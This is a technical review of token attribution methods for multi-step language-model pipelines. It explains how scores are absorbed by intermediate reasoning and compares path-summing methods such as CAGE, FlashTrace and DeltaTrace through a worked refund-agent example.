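# Token-level attribution across multi-step agent pipelines: tracing which inputs shaped the final answer

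## Pipelines, attribution scores and the questions they answer

Token attribution is a family of techniques for estimating which parts of a text influenced what a language model wrote after reading it. Each technique takes the model's input and output and scores every part of the input. The parts may be single tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), sentences or whole documents. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the usual definition of influence, which is that a part influenced the output if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates.

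Researchers built most of these techniques for a single model call. Many systems now reach an answer through a pipeline, a chain of steps in which later steps read text that earlier ones produced. A step may be a model call, a call to a tool such as a database, or one segment of a longer generated text. An intermediate output is text that one step writes and a later step reads, such as a note or a passage of reasoning. An original input is text that enters from outside, such as a user's message or a retrieved document. Someone checking the final answer usually wants to know about the original inputs, but each attribution score covers only one step.

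For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop might read three facts: the customer bought the item ten days ago (A), the item is unopened (B), and the customer attached a receipt (C). Step 1 writes a note that contains the word "eligible" only if A and B hold. Step 2 grants the refund only if the note contains "eligible" and C holds. All three facts hold, and the customer gets the refund.

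The agent refuses if any one of the three facts is removed and both steps are run again, so by that test all three shaped the answer. But step 2 was decided by the note and the receipt, so a method that scores step 2 alone will tend to credit the note and leave little for A and B. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect absorption. An analyst can trace the decision back to A and B in two broad ways. One is to score each step separately and then combine the scores, which gives a composed attribution. The other is to treat the whole pipeline as one function from A, B and C to the decision and score that, which gives an end-to-end attribution.

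### What the later step can read

The description of the refund agent omits an important detail, which is the text that step 2 receives. In one design, the agent works in a single growing context. The three facts come first, step 1 appends its note, and step 2 continues from everything so far. Pan and colleagues represent such a context as the input, intermediate reasoning and output joined end to end. A model that reasons at length before answering works this way, and so does a chat agent that keeps the whole conversation in its context.

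In this design, A can influence the decision indirectly through the note. It may also do so directly, because step 2 can look back at the purchase date and recheck it. Whether the model does this has to be tested, and it may vary from one refund to the next.

In the other design the steps are separate calls, and step 2 receives only the note and C. A and B can then influence step 2 only through the note, and A has no score at that step because it was never part of the input. With a shared context, A does have a score at step 2, and a low one is evidence (of varying quality) that the model relied on the note and did not recheck the date.

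An attribution graph shows the possible routes. Its nodes are pieces of text, and its weighted edges are single-step scores. If the steps run as separate calls, the graph has four edges: A to note, B to note, note to decision, and C to decision. A shared context adds edges from A and B straight to the decision, and one from C to the note if the receipt was already in the context when the agent wrote the note. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build such a graph over a prompt and the model's successive outputs. They note that when the model generates only one token or sentence, their method reduces to ordinary attribution, because there is no earlier output for influence to pass through.

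Much of the evidence on tracing comes from settings in which the steps share one context. Pan and colleagues study one model's own reasoning. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) studies recorded conversations between a user, an assistant and its tools, and its benchmark does not cover transcripts with several agents. Results from either study may not carry over to pipelines in which each step receives only a short message from the one before.

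### How to score a single step

A base attribution is a method for scoring one step. Let f(x) be a number that describes the step's output, such as the log-probability that the model writes "granted", and let x₁ to x_d be the parts of its input. Most methods measure change against a baseline x′, a reference input such as blank or deleted text. To illustrate, we can treat step 1 as the product A × B, where each fact is 1 if present and 0 if absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, uses the same product as its running example.

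Leave-one-out ablation removes one part at a time and records the drop:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

For step 1, removing either A or B changes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2 although the output changed by only 1, so they lack completeness, the property that scores sum to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. Duplicates can instead make the total too low. If the customer had attached two copies of the receipt, removing either copy alone would change nothing, and both would score 0. A common remedy is to delete many random subsets of the input and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts remain, using the fitted coefficients as the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with between 32 and 256 deletions per explained output.

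Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with interactions by averaging. Add the parts one by one in some order, record how much the output changes when part i arrives, and average over all d! orders:

φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ over orders [ v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i) ]

Here v is the output when only the listed parts are present. In step 1, the two facts can be added in either order. The first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each fact gets an average score of ½. The scores sum to the total change, a property called efficiency in this literature and equivalent to completeness. The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d parts, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts, so analysts sample orders or subsets instead.

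Gradient methods use calculus in place of deletion. The plain gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output would change if part i changed slightly. For text, the analyst differentiates with respect to the embedding, the vector that represents each token inside the model. A gradient can be close to zero for a part that mattered a great deal, because the function may be locally flat at the actual input. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

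IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

It satisfies completeness for sufficiently smooth functions. On A × B, with both facts absent in the baseline, each again gets ½. Sarpong and Commey then use a baseline where A is already present, and the scores become 0 for A and 1 for B. For the refund agent, this compares the actual case with one in which the customer bought the item ten days ago but had opened it. B correctly gets all the credit in that comparison.

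Relevance propagation starts from the output value and hands it back through the network layer by layer. A unit j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer. AttnLRP is a version for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Information flow routes (IFR) is a related method that scores a contribution z to an internal vector y by how much smaller y would be without it: max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖), where ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values.

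Attention averages use weights that a transformer already computes. At each layer, several attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights control how much information each token passes forward. Averaging a token's weights over all layers and heads gives a score that takes very little extra computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that this score comes close to ablation for some models but is quite inaccurate for others.

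Their own method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), keeps the attention weights but learns which heads deserve trust:

scoreᵢ = Σ over layers l and heads h of θₗₕ · aₗₕ(i)

where aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to part i, averaged over the output tokens. To find the coefficients θ they took 2,000 training examples, deleted random halves of the input 32 times for each, and fitted θ so that the scores predicted the effect of the deletions. That costs about 64,000 forward passes (single runs of the model over a text), but only once per model. On new examples AT2 performed about as well as fitting fresh deletions every time, and coefficients from a generic dataset worked nearly as well as coefficients from the task at hand. Since AT2 learns from deletions, it cannot be more right about influence than deletion is.

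| Method | What it needs from the model | Cost per explained output | Do the scores add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out ablation | Probability of a given output text | One forward pass per part | No |
| Shapley values | Probability of a given output text | 2^d evaluations, or fewer with sampling | Yes, to the change from the baseline |
| Plain gradient | Weights, for a backward pass | One backward pass | No |
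| Integrated Gradients | Weights, for backward passes | Typically 20 to 300 backward passes | Yes, if the function is smooth |
| Relevance propagation | Weights and internal activations | One backward pass | Yes, to the output score itself |
| Average attention | Attention weights | One forward pass | No |
| AT2 | Attention weights or hidden states, and trained coefficients | Less than half a forward pass, after training | No |

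Only ablation and Shapley values work without access to the model's internals, but both still need the probability of a fixed piece of text, which a service that returns only generated text does not provide. One workaround is to have an open model read the transcript in place of the closed one. Tang and colleagues did this for conversations that GPT-4.1 had generated, and the attribution methods ranked in the same order as when the open models had written the text themselves.

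That is encouraging about methods, but it does not show that two models would give the same scores. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared deletion scores between pairs of models and found a median agreement of 0.451 for deleted sentences and 0.168 for single deleted words. When an open model stood in for a closed one, the sentence-level figure was 0.404. A stand-in therefore seems usable as a rough guide to which sentences mattered, but a poor guide to which words did. Tang and colleagues score sentences and report whole conversation turns, which is safer than scoring single words.

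### Five choices that fix what a score means

Two analysts can run the same method on the same refund and get different scores without either making a mistake. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, traces this to five choices that papers often leave unstated:

- The model score, which is the number that the attribution divides up. It could be the probability of "granted", the logarithm of that probability, or the logit (the raw value from which the model computes the probability).
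- What the analyst holds fixed. A fixed piece of text stays in the input at its actual value but takes no part in the deletions or the integration path.
- The output under explanation, which might be the single word "granted" or the note and the decision together.
- The generation process. Nguyen has in mind the difference between writing token by token and refining a whole text in stages. For a pipeline, this is also the natural place to record whether the steps share a context.
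- The eligible features, meaning the parts that can receive a score at all: A, B and C only, or the note as well.

In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir", and the analyst wants to explain "noir". If the model's own earlier words can receive attribution, the score concentrates on "Le chien est", which does help predict the next word. If those words are held fixed and only the prompt can receive attribution, the score moves to "black". Both attribution maps are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the first that the prompt did not matter. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

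Nguyen tested how much these choices matter by changing them one at a time, using Integrated Gradients on 120 short questions and a small open model. When every token could receive attribution, the model's own generated words received 29%, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the formatting tokens around the conversation the remaining 36%. Holding the generated words fixed moved their share to the prompt and also reordered the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.63, and about half of the top five tokens changed. Even switching from the logit to the log-probability of the same word gave a rank correlation of 0.57.

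These measurements cover one method on answers of at most 16 tokens, so the percentages should not be expected to hold for long pipelines. The reordering is more worrying, because a reader who looks only at the top few tokens would draw a different conclusion.

The analyst can also hold the model's internal decisions fixed. Nguyen's test model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. When the router reselected sub-networks at every point on the integration path, the scores missed the true change in output by a median of 47% at 200 steps. Freezing the router's selections cut the error to 17%. The token rankings still beat random orderings on 91% of outputs in a deletion test, so a failure of completeness does not by itself make a ranking useless.

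### Keeping the note or writing it again

For a pipeline, the most consequential choice is what to do with intermediate outputs. Suppose the refund agent works in a shared context and an analyst deletes A, the purchase date.

If the analyst keeps the original note, step 2 still reads "eligible" and finds the receipt. Unless the model was rechecking the date, the probability of a refund barely changes and A scores close to zero. This procedure measures direct influence, and it would always give exactly zero if each step were a separate call.

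If the analyst reruns step 1 without A, the new note lacks the word "eligible" and the agent refuses the refund. A now gets full credit, because the procedure measures direct and indirect influence together. Rerunning the step takes more computation, and a model that samples its words may write a different note even with the same input, so one changed decision is weak evidence that deleting A caused the change.

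There is a procedure in between, and it is easy to confuse with the other two. The analyst keeps the original text but scores the note and the decision jointly. The log-probability of the two together splits into a sum:

log p(note and decision | A, B, C) = log p(note | A, B, C) + log p(decision | A, B, C, note)

Deleting A hardly affects the last term, but it makes an "eligible" note much less likely, so the sum falls and A receives a high score without any regeneration. However, the score counts every effect A had on the note, whether or not it was relevant to the answer. If the note also greeted the customer by name, the message containing the name would score high despite having no bearing on the refund. Pan and colleagues use this joint score in their deletion tests, which cover the reasoning and the answer together. Their results therefore show what shaped the whole generated text,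 which is close to what shaped the answer only when most of the reasoning was needed for it.

Nguyen's practical rule is that a test should match the question the attribution was meant to answer. The test should change only the eligible parts, keep fixed whatever the attribution kept fixed, and measure the same score. Testing a fixed-text attribution by regenerating the text would penalise it for leaving out influence it was not meant to measure.

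### Measures of a good trace

Some measures compare a trace with a known answer. Others test its faithfulness, the degree to which scores match what happens when someone changes or removes the scored text. A few recur throughout this literature:

- Recovery rate is the share of the input tokens known to matter that appear in the top 10% of the ranking, leaving generated tokens out of the ranking.
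- RISE deletes input tokens from the highest score down and takes the area under the curve of the output's remaining probability. Lower is better, and only the order of the scores counts.
- MAS runs the same deletions and adds a penalty wherever the share of the score removed so far does not match the fall in the output. Lower is again better.
- Edge precision is the share of links in a predicted graph that the reference graph also contains, edge recall is the share of reference links that the prediction found, and edge F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).
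- Source recall is the share of the original inputs in the reference graph that the trace reached.

RISE and MAS can be computed in more than one way when scores are negative, as they are for text that made the output less likely. *DeltaTrace* (2026) ranks tokens by their signed scores for RISE but sets negative scores to zero for MAS. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with questions about images, also runs the deletion curve in reverse, adding the top-scoring tokens back to see how fast the output recovers.

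The refund agent illustrates the edge measures. With separate calls, its reference graph has four links. The decision depends on the note and on C, and the note depends on A and on B. Suppose a trace links the decision to the note, C and A. Two of its three links are correct, so precision is 2/3. Those two are half of the four reference links, so recall is 1/2 and F1 is about 0.57. Source recall is 2/3 because the trace includes A and C but not B. A counts as a correct source even though the trace links it directly to the decision instead of through the note.

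## Why a single attribution pass stops at the intermediate text

Absorption happens in the refund pipeline because the note already contains what step 2 needed from the purchase date (A) and the unopened item (B). Once the word "eligible" is in the input alongside the receipt (C), the two facts add almost no information about the decision:

p(granted | A, B, C, note) ≈ p(granted | C, note)

Statisticians say that the note screens off A and B from the decision, meaning that once the note is fixed, A and B have little or no effect on the decision's probability. They have no effect if the note and the decision come from separate calls, and in a shared context they have an effect only to the extent that the model rechecks the facts. Most base attribution methods measure how this probability would respond to a change in A with the note held fixed, so the weaker the effect, the closer A's score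 is to zero.

### Why later tokens rely on nearby text

Reasoning models often write such a note without being asked. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Echoes as Anchors* that three open models restated the question at the start of 71% to 86% of their solutions to school maths problems. In correct solutions by one distilled DeepSeek model, the generated tokens gave 13.69% of their last-layer attention to the restatement and 5.77% to the question itself. The restatements averaged about 219 tokens, and a long passage collects more attention because it has more tokens. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the first 32 generated tokens alone received 10.61% of attention averaged over all layers, against 8.45% for the entire question.

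Distance also affects how much attention an input receives. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three distilled versions of the DeepSeek R1 reasoning model and found that the answer attended much more to the reasoning than to the user's query. They suggest this is partly because the query is short and far from the answer. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) tested distance separately by inserting neutral filler between a key insight in the reasoning and the answer. The answer's attention scores for the insight fell as the gap grew, even though the insight itself did not change. An original input at the start of a long context may therefore receive less attention than a recent note containing the same fact.

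Attention shows what a model reads, which is weaker evidence of influence than a direct test of what its answer depends on. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test using pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They took the model's internal activations at the single reasoning token that stated the answer and copied them from one run into the other. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch to the other answer, this moved the output by up to about 0.5. The question in the context still named the original shape, so the output depended partly on the reasoning even when it conflicted with the question.

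Some models feed vectors, called continuous thoughts, back into themselves between question and answer instead of writing words. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) replaced the early thoughts in such models with noise, restored the original last thought just before the answer, and found that the last thought was sufficient to produce the answer. About half of the first-layer attention at that point went to the last thought, and only 2.3% went to the part of the prompt that described the problem. This is probably close to an extreme case, because an ordinary note is made of words and may carry less information than a vector.

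The effect can be severe when the source is an image. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence*, an officer's cap is key evidence for the answer, but direct attribution ranks the cap 164th among 176 image patches. The cap rises to 2nd once the scores include influence that passed through reasoning words such as "wearing" and "badge".

### The experiment behind FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues ran a small experiment to motivate FlashTrace, their method for passing credit back through a model's reasoning. They used a task from RULER, a benchmark of synthetic problems in long texts, in which the model must follow a chain of assignments (X1 = V, X2 = X1 and so on) scattered among filler. Qwen-3 8B, an open model, solved the problem correctly both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Pan and colleagues then used AttnLRP, the relevance propagation method for transformers,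 to attribute the answer to everything before it.

About 19% of the attribution score reached the original input when the model answered directly, compared with 7% when it wrote out its reasoning. The recovery rate for the known key tokens fell from 26% to 9%. The paper's latest revision, from May 2026, has the same figures.

The fall in recovery is the more serious result. If every input token lost the same proportion of its score, the ranking would stay the same and the input's smaller share would be harmless. In their later comparisons, Pan and colleagues discard the scores on generated text and rescale the rest to sum to 1, which corrects the input's share without changing the order of its tokens. A random ordering would put about 10% of the key tokens in the top 10%, so a recovery rate of 9% is no better than chance.

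These numbers are weak evidence. According to an appendix, the experiment used a single example. The paper also names two different methods for the recovery figures, AttnLRP in the main text and a perturbation method in the appendix. It describes about 80% of the direct answer's score as falling on reasoning tokens, although that answer had no written reasoning. That score presumably went to earlier words of the answer itself, which would mean that even a short answer absorbs much of the attribution.

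Larger tests give mixed results. On four versions of the same task, with 100 examples each and written reasoning throughout, Pan and colleagues report that AttnLRP recovered between 17% and 23% of the key tokens. *DeltaTrace* reports far higher figures for AttnLRP on the same examples. On the two versions where both papers selected the top 10%, it reports 83% and 71%, while Pan and colleagues report 21% and 23%. The main stated difference is that *DeltaTrace* measured recovery within the passage body. Much of the apparent damage may therefore come from question and formatting tokens taking the top ranks, rather than from poor ordering within the passage. The evidence that reasoning text takes a large share of the score looks solid, but how much it disrupts the ranking of the inputs is still uncertain. Neither paper compares direct and reasoned answers on a large sample.

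### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen's measurement, described earlier, shows absorption even in very short answers. The model's own words received slightly more of the score than the question did, and formatting tokens received the most. Much of the formatting tokens' share went to the first token of the text, which is an attention sink, a token that attracts weight without carrying content.

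Nguyen illustrates the self-attribution fallacy with a model that includes a false detail in its summary of a document. An analyst attributes that detail to all the text before it, both the document and the summary so far. The preceding words of the summary receive most of the score and the document receives little. The fallacy is to conclude that the model made up the detail from its own words and that the document had no influence.

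The preceding words of a sentence nearly always help to predict the next one, so their high score doesn't rule out the document's influence. To test whether the document led to the false detail, the analyst has to keep the summary fixed up to that point and score only the document. An attribution to the preceding words directs attention to how the model generates text, while an attribution to the document directs it to a passage that someone could correct.

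When the summary repeats a detail, the analyst should explain the first occurrence. Suppose the summary gives a wrong year in its second sentence and repeats it in the fifth. If the analyst explains the year in the fifth sentence with the earlier sentences held fixed, the document will again score low, because the fixed text already contains the wrong year.

### A failed method or a misread score

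Pan and colleagues treat absorption as a failure of existing methods, which stop at the reasoning when the user wanted the source. Nguyen argues that the scores correctly measure local influence and that people misread them as measuring the prompt's influence. Both accept that the nearby text helped determine the answer, so they disagree mostly about what attribution should measure, and this leads them to different remedies.

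Pan and colleagues propose tracing further back. In the refund example, step 2 behaves like the product note × C, so Shapley values give ½ to the note and ½ to the receipt. The analyst then attributes the note to the inputs of step 1. The note's credit is split equally between A and B, so each receives ¼ of the total.

Nguyen would restate the question by holding the generated text fixed. The prompt's scores then add up to what the prompt contributed given the words already written, which can be much less than its total contribution.

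*DeltaTrace* offers a version of this that explains the reasoning and the answer together. The method runs the model twice over the same stored response, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. The quantity to explain is the difference in the log-probability of the response:

ΔF = log p(response | real prompt) − log p(response | masked prompt)

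The method works backward through the network, taking the actual change in each operation's output between the two runs and dividing it among that operation's inputs. Where two changing inputs are multiplied, it splits their interaction equally, so on A × B each fact would get ½. Generated tokens receive no score because they are the same in both runs, and the prompt tokens' scores add up to ΔF.

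On Qwen-3 8B, *DeltaTrace* reports better deletion scores than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks by RISE and 11 by MAS, without hopping back through the reasoning. This suggests that restating the question can achieve much of what tracing does. However, the deletion test probably favors DeltaTrace, because both measure the same response score and use the same masking token.

### Whether a fixed note can reveal A and B

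Whether the restated question helps with the refund depends on which text the analyst explains. Suppose the steps are separate calls. Step 1 writes "eligible" with probability 0.98 if A and B both hold, and 0.02 otherwise. Step 2 grants the refund with probability 0.98 if the note contains "eligible" and C holds, and 0.02 otherwise. The table shows how far the log-probability falls under each of the three procedures described earlier when the analyst removes one fact.

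| Fact removed | Decision only, original note kept | Note and decision together, original text kept | Decision only, both steps rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bought ten days ago) | 0 | 3.89 | 3.20 |
| B (unopened) | 0 | 3.89 | 3.20 |
| C (receipt) | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.87 |

Fixing the text worked in Nguyen's translation example because the fixed words contain nothing about colour, so the model still had to get "noir" from "black" in the prompt. The refund note, however, already contains the conclusion that A and B supported. Fixing generated text can reveal a source's influence only if that text does not already supply what the source contributed.

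In a shared context, A and B could score above zero in the first column if the model referred back to them. Hao and colleagues give some evidence that this can help. They took maths problems that a model had got wrong, cut its solution in half, and let it continue either directly or after a phrase that introduced another look at the question. The distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy was 15.85% without the phrase and 26.22% with it. The question was evidently still useful after half the reasoning was written, but a model may not return to it without a prompt.

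Explaining the note and the decision together does reveal A and B, and here the scores are close to those from rerunning both steps. But this agreement depends on step 2 using the note. Suppose step 2 ignores it and grants a refund to anyone with a receipt. Removing A still makes the original note unlikely, so the joint score still gives A 3.89. Rerunning both steps correctly gives A zero, since the customer would have got the refund anyway. Tracing back also gives A zero, because the note's score at step 2 is zero, so no credit passes back to A.

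## Adding up influence along every path through the generated text

The refund pipeline contains a single note, so an analyst can trace credit back through it by hand. A reasoning model may write dozens of sentences before it answers, and each one can draw on any sentence before it. With 20 generated sentences, there are 524,288 paths from an original input to the last sentence, because each of the 19 sentences in between can be on the path or off it. Following only the strongest path, though simpler, can miss much of an input's influence. In the officer's cap example from *Tracing the Evidence*, the strongest path alone raised the cap only to 51st place, compared with 2nd place when all paths were included.

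Adding up every path takes little computation once the single-step scores exist. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which does it with one matrix formula and can use any base attribution method.

### From base scores to a graph

CAGE starts once the model has finished writing. The analyst builds the attribution graph in three steps:

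1. Use the base method to score every generated token against all the text before it, including the earlier generated tokens.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each generated token's scores by their total, so that they sum to one.

If Tᵢⱼ is the raw score of token j in explaining token i, the edge from j to i has the weight

Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0)

Row i of the matrix A therefore gives each source's share of the influence on token i. Prompt tokens have rows of zeros because the model did not generate them.

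Walker and Ewetz use sentences as the nodes in their experiments. They average the token scores over each pair of sentences when using gradient methods, and remove whole sentences when using simple deletion.

Suppose the refund agent works in a shared context, and an analyst deletes each piece of text in turn to explain the decision. The log-probability of "granted" falls by 2.4 without the note, by 1.2 without the receipt (C) and by 0.4 without the purchase date (A). It rises by 0.1 without the fact that the item is unopened (B), so B has a raw score of −0.1. CAGE sets this score to zero and divides the others by their sum, 4.0. The decision's weights are then 0.6 on the note, 0.3 on C and 0.1 on A. Assume also that the note's weights are 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B.

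This takes more work than explaining the decision alone, because the analyst needs a row of scores for every generated sentence. Deletion is manageable, since one forward pass with a sentence blanked out shows the change in all later sentences. Gradient methods need at least one backward pass per generated token, which takes a lot of compute for long reasoning. FlashTrace uses less compute by approximating the result with a few hops back over whole spans of text.

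### Summing the paths

The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. The path from A through the note to the decision has weight 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. To get an input's total score, the analyst adds up the weights of all its paths. The matrix A holds the paths with one edge, A² holds the sums over paths with two edges, and so on:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and each row of Y gives the total influence of all earlier text on one generated sentence.

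The series ends because every edge leads to later text. With n generated sentences, no path can have more than n edges, so every power of A above the nth is zero. The formula is therefore an exact sum over the graph's paths.

The table below shows the resulting scores for the refund. The last column shows the scores from direct influence alone, rescaled to sum to one.

| Original input | Direct | Through the note | Total | Direct only, rescaled |
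|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bought ten days ago) | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| B (unopened) | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C (receipt) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Counting only direct influence gives the receipt three quarters of the credit and B none, although the agent would have refused the refund without B. The path sum gives B as much credit as the receipt and ranks A first because A has two paths to the decision.

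The totals sum to one in any graph that CAGE builds. The first generated sentence can draw only on the prompt, so its shares all belong to original inputs. The second may draw partly on the first, but the analyst can replace that share with the first sentence's sources without changing the total. The same replacement works for every later sentence. One can also picture a random walk that starts at the decision and repeatedly steps back to a source, choosing each source with probability equal to its edge weight. An input's score is the probability that the walk ends there.

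One equation in the paper needs care. Equation 3 computes the scores of a generated token from its direct scores plus the rows of the earlier tokens it draws on. Read literally, with the original matrix A throughout, it includes only paths of one or two edges. It matches the closed form only if each earlier token's row already contains that token's total scores:

total(i) = A(i) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · total(j)

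The recursive and literal readings give the same scores in the refund example because its longest path has only two edges. Suppose the agent also writes a summary between the note and the decision. The summary gets 0.8 of its influence from the note and 0.2 from C, and the decision gets 0.5 from the summary, 0.3 from the note and 0.2 from C. The recursive reading gives A 0.35, B 0.35 and C 0.30. The literal reading gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, which leaves out the 0.4 that should pass through both the summary and the note. Walker and Ewetz state that the scores sum to one, so they must intend the recursive reading.

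The analyst must also choose which generated text to explain. If the selected output contains several sentences, CAGE adds up their rows of Y. In the original refund example, explaining the note and the decision together gives A 0.9, B 0.8 and C 0.3, because everything that shaped the note counts once for the note and again for its effect on the decision. An analyst who cares about the refund should select only the decision.

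### What the shares leave out

Dividing each row by its total discards the size of the scores. Suppose the agent begins every reply with "Let me check the policy", whatever the customer has written. Deleting any part of the prompt barely changes the probability of that sentence, so its raw scores are close to zero and mostly noise. CAGE still rescales them to sum to one. If a later sentence draws on this opening, CAGE passes the opening's credit back to whichever prompt sentences happened to get the largest noisy scores. If none of the raw scores is positive, the formula divides by zero.

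A second problem comes from treating a whole sentence as one node. Suppose the note again contains a greeting with the customer's name, and draws 0.3 on the message containing the name, 0.35 on A and 0.35 on B. The decision draws 0.6 on the note, so the irrelevant message receives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The graph shows that the decision used the note, but not which part. Splitting the greeting and the verdict into separate nodes would fix this case, but would add more rows to score.

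In one of the paper's own examples, the prompt lists several facts, the generated text repeats three of them, and the analyst uses CAGE to trace what influenced the second and third. CAGE also credits the prompt fact that the model repeated first. Walker and Ewetz see this as evidence that the model keeps track of what it has listed to avoid repeating it. They may be right, but the first repeated fact would also help predict the later ones if it only set the format of the list, and CAGE would trace that influence back to the same prompt sentence.

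### Attention rollout, the earlier model

The rule of multiplying along paths and adding across them is older than reasoning models. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, used it to trace information through the layers of a single network. In the higher layers, each position already mixes information from many tokens, so attention to a position does not show which input word mattered. Their method, attention rollout, averages the attention heads in each layer and mixes the result equally with the identity matrix:

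A = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I

where W is the layer's attention matrix. The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each position's content forward unchanged. Multiplying these matrices from the top layer down to the first then gives the share of each input token in each final position.

Rollout needs only one product because every path crosses the same number of layers. CAGE has to add up a series of powers because its paths vary in length. A sentence may draw on the prompt directly or through many earlier sentences.

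Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with a deletion test on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with the deletion scores was 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Neither method was much use on a pretrained sentiment model, where the final-layer correlations with input gradients over 100 examples were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

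The same paper tests an alternative called attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the largest flow that can reach each input. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight. In the refund graph, this would give A 0.6, B 0.5 and C 0.3, which no longer sum to one because the method computes each input's flow separately. Attention flow matched rollout at the final layer of the small model and correlated better with deletion in the middle layers, but it takes far longer to compute. Multiplication is therefore one of several reasonable rules, and its main advantage is convenience.

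Abnar and Zuidema also warn that they tested only models in which every token can attend to every other token. In models that write text from left to right, more positions can attend to early tokens, which biases both methods towards the start of the input. CAGE avoids one source of this bias because it has no edges between prompt tokens, so credit that reaches a prompt token cannot pass to earlier ones. However, its base scores may still favour early tokens.

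### The case for positive scores and linear propagation

The path sum treats influence as linear. If the note provides 60% of the decision's credit and A provides half of the note's, then A receives 30% of the decision's credit through the note, regardless of what else the agent read. Walker and Ewetz call this an abstraction and say they do not intend to reproduce the transformer's full nonlinearity. They defend it by pointing to common practice, including rollout, relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and methods that fit a linear model near one input.

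The comparison with Integrated Gradients is weaker than it looks. Integrated Gradients produces scores that add up to the total change in output, even when the function is nonlinear. CAGE multiplies scores computed separately for each step, and its formula doesn't guarantee that the product matches the effect of changing the original input. The defence shows that the assumption is reasonable, but its accuracy has to be judged from the experiments.

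Their reason for dropping negative scores is more practical. Negative weights can make the totals change sign from one sentence to the next, grow very large or cancel each other out. They note that relevance propagation and a gradient method called guided backpropagation also suppress negative signals at intermediate stages. But dropping negative scores removes evidence against the answer from the trace, and a source whose positive and negative routes cancel still receives credit for the positive one.

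*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT, which divides the reasoning into units and builds a causal model relating each unit to the log-probability of later ones, rather than composing ready-made base scores. Estimating the units' importance takes a number of forward passes proportional to the number of units and requires no access to the model's internals. The paper reports more faithful attributions than alternative methods on five datasets and four reasoning models.

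### How much CAGE improved the scores

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used three datasets:

- Facts gives the model nine claims from Wikipedia and a continuation that repeats three of them. The task is to explain two of the repeated claims.
- Math contains school word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted among the relevant ones.
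- MorehopQA contains questions that require several pieces of information from a longer text.

They combined CAGE with five base methods. The first, sentence deletion, is leave-one-out ablation that replaces each sentence with end-of-text markers. Context length probing makes the same replacements but measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next words. ReAGent replaces text with plausible alternatives from another language model. The last two are Integrated Gradients and a variant that multiplies its scores by attention. They compared each combination with the same base method counting only the prompt's direct influence.

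The largest gains are on Math, where the paper measures attribution coverage. A relevant sentence counts as covered if its share of the total score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share among the relevant sentences. With three relevant sentences, for example, each needs between 1/6 and 1/2 of the total score. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The largest improvement was 134%, for ReAGent on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where coverage rose from 0.196 to 0.458.

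The gains varied widely by base method, averaging about 87% for ReAGent and sentence deletion but only about 6% for the two gradient methods. All three losses were small and occurred with gradient methods. The largest relative loss was from 0.160 to 0.151, for Integrated Gradients on the larger Llama model. CAGE did not make up for a weaker base method. Sentence deletion with CAGE scored 0.42 to 0.44, while Integrated Gradients without it scored 0.55 on the smaller Llama model and 0.58 on the larger Qwen model.

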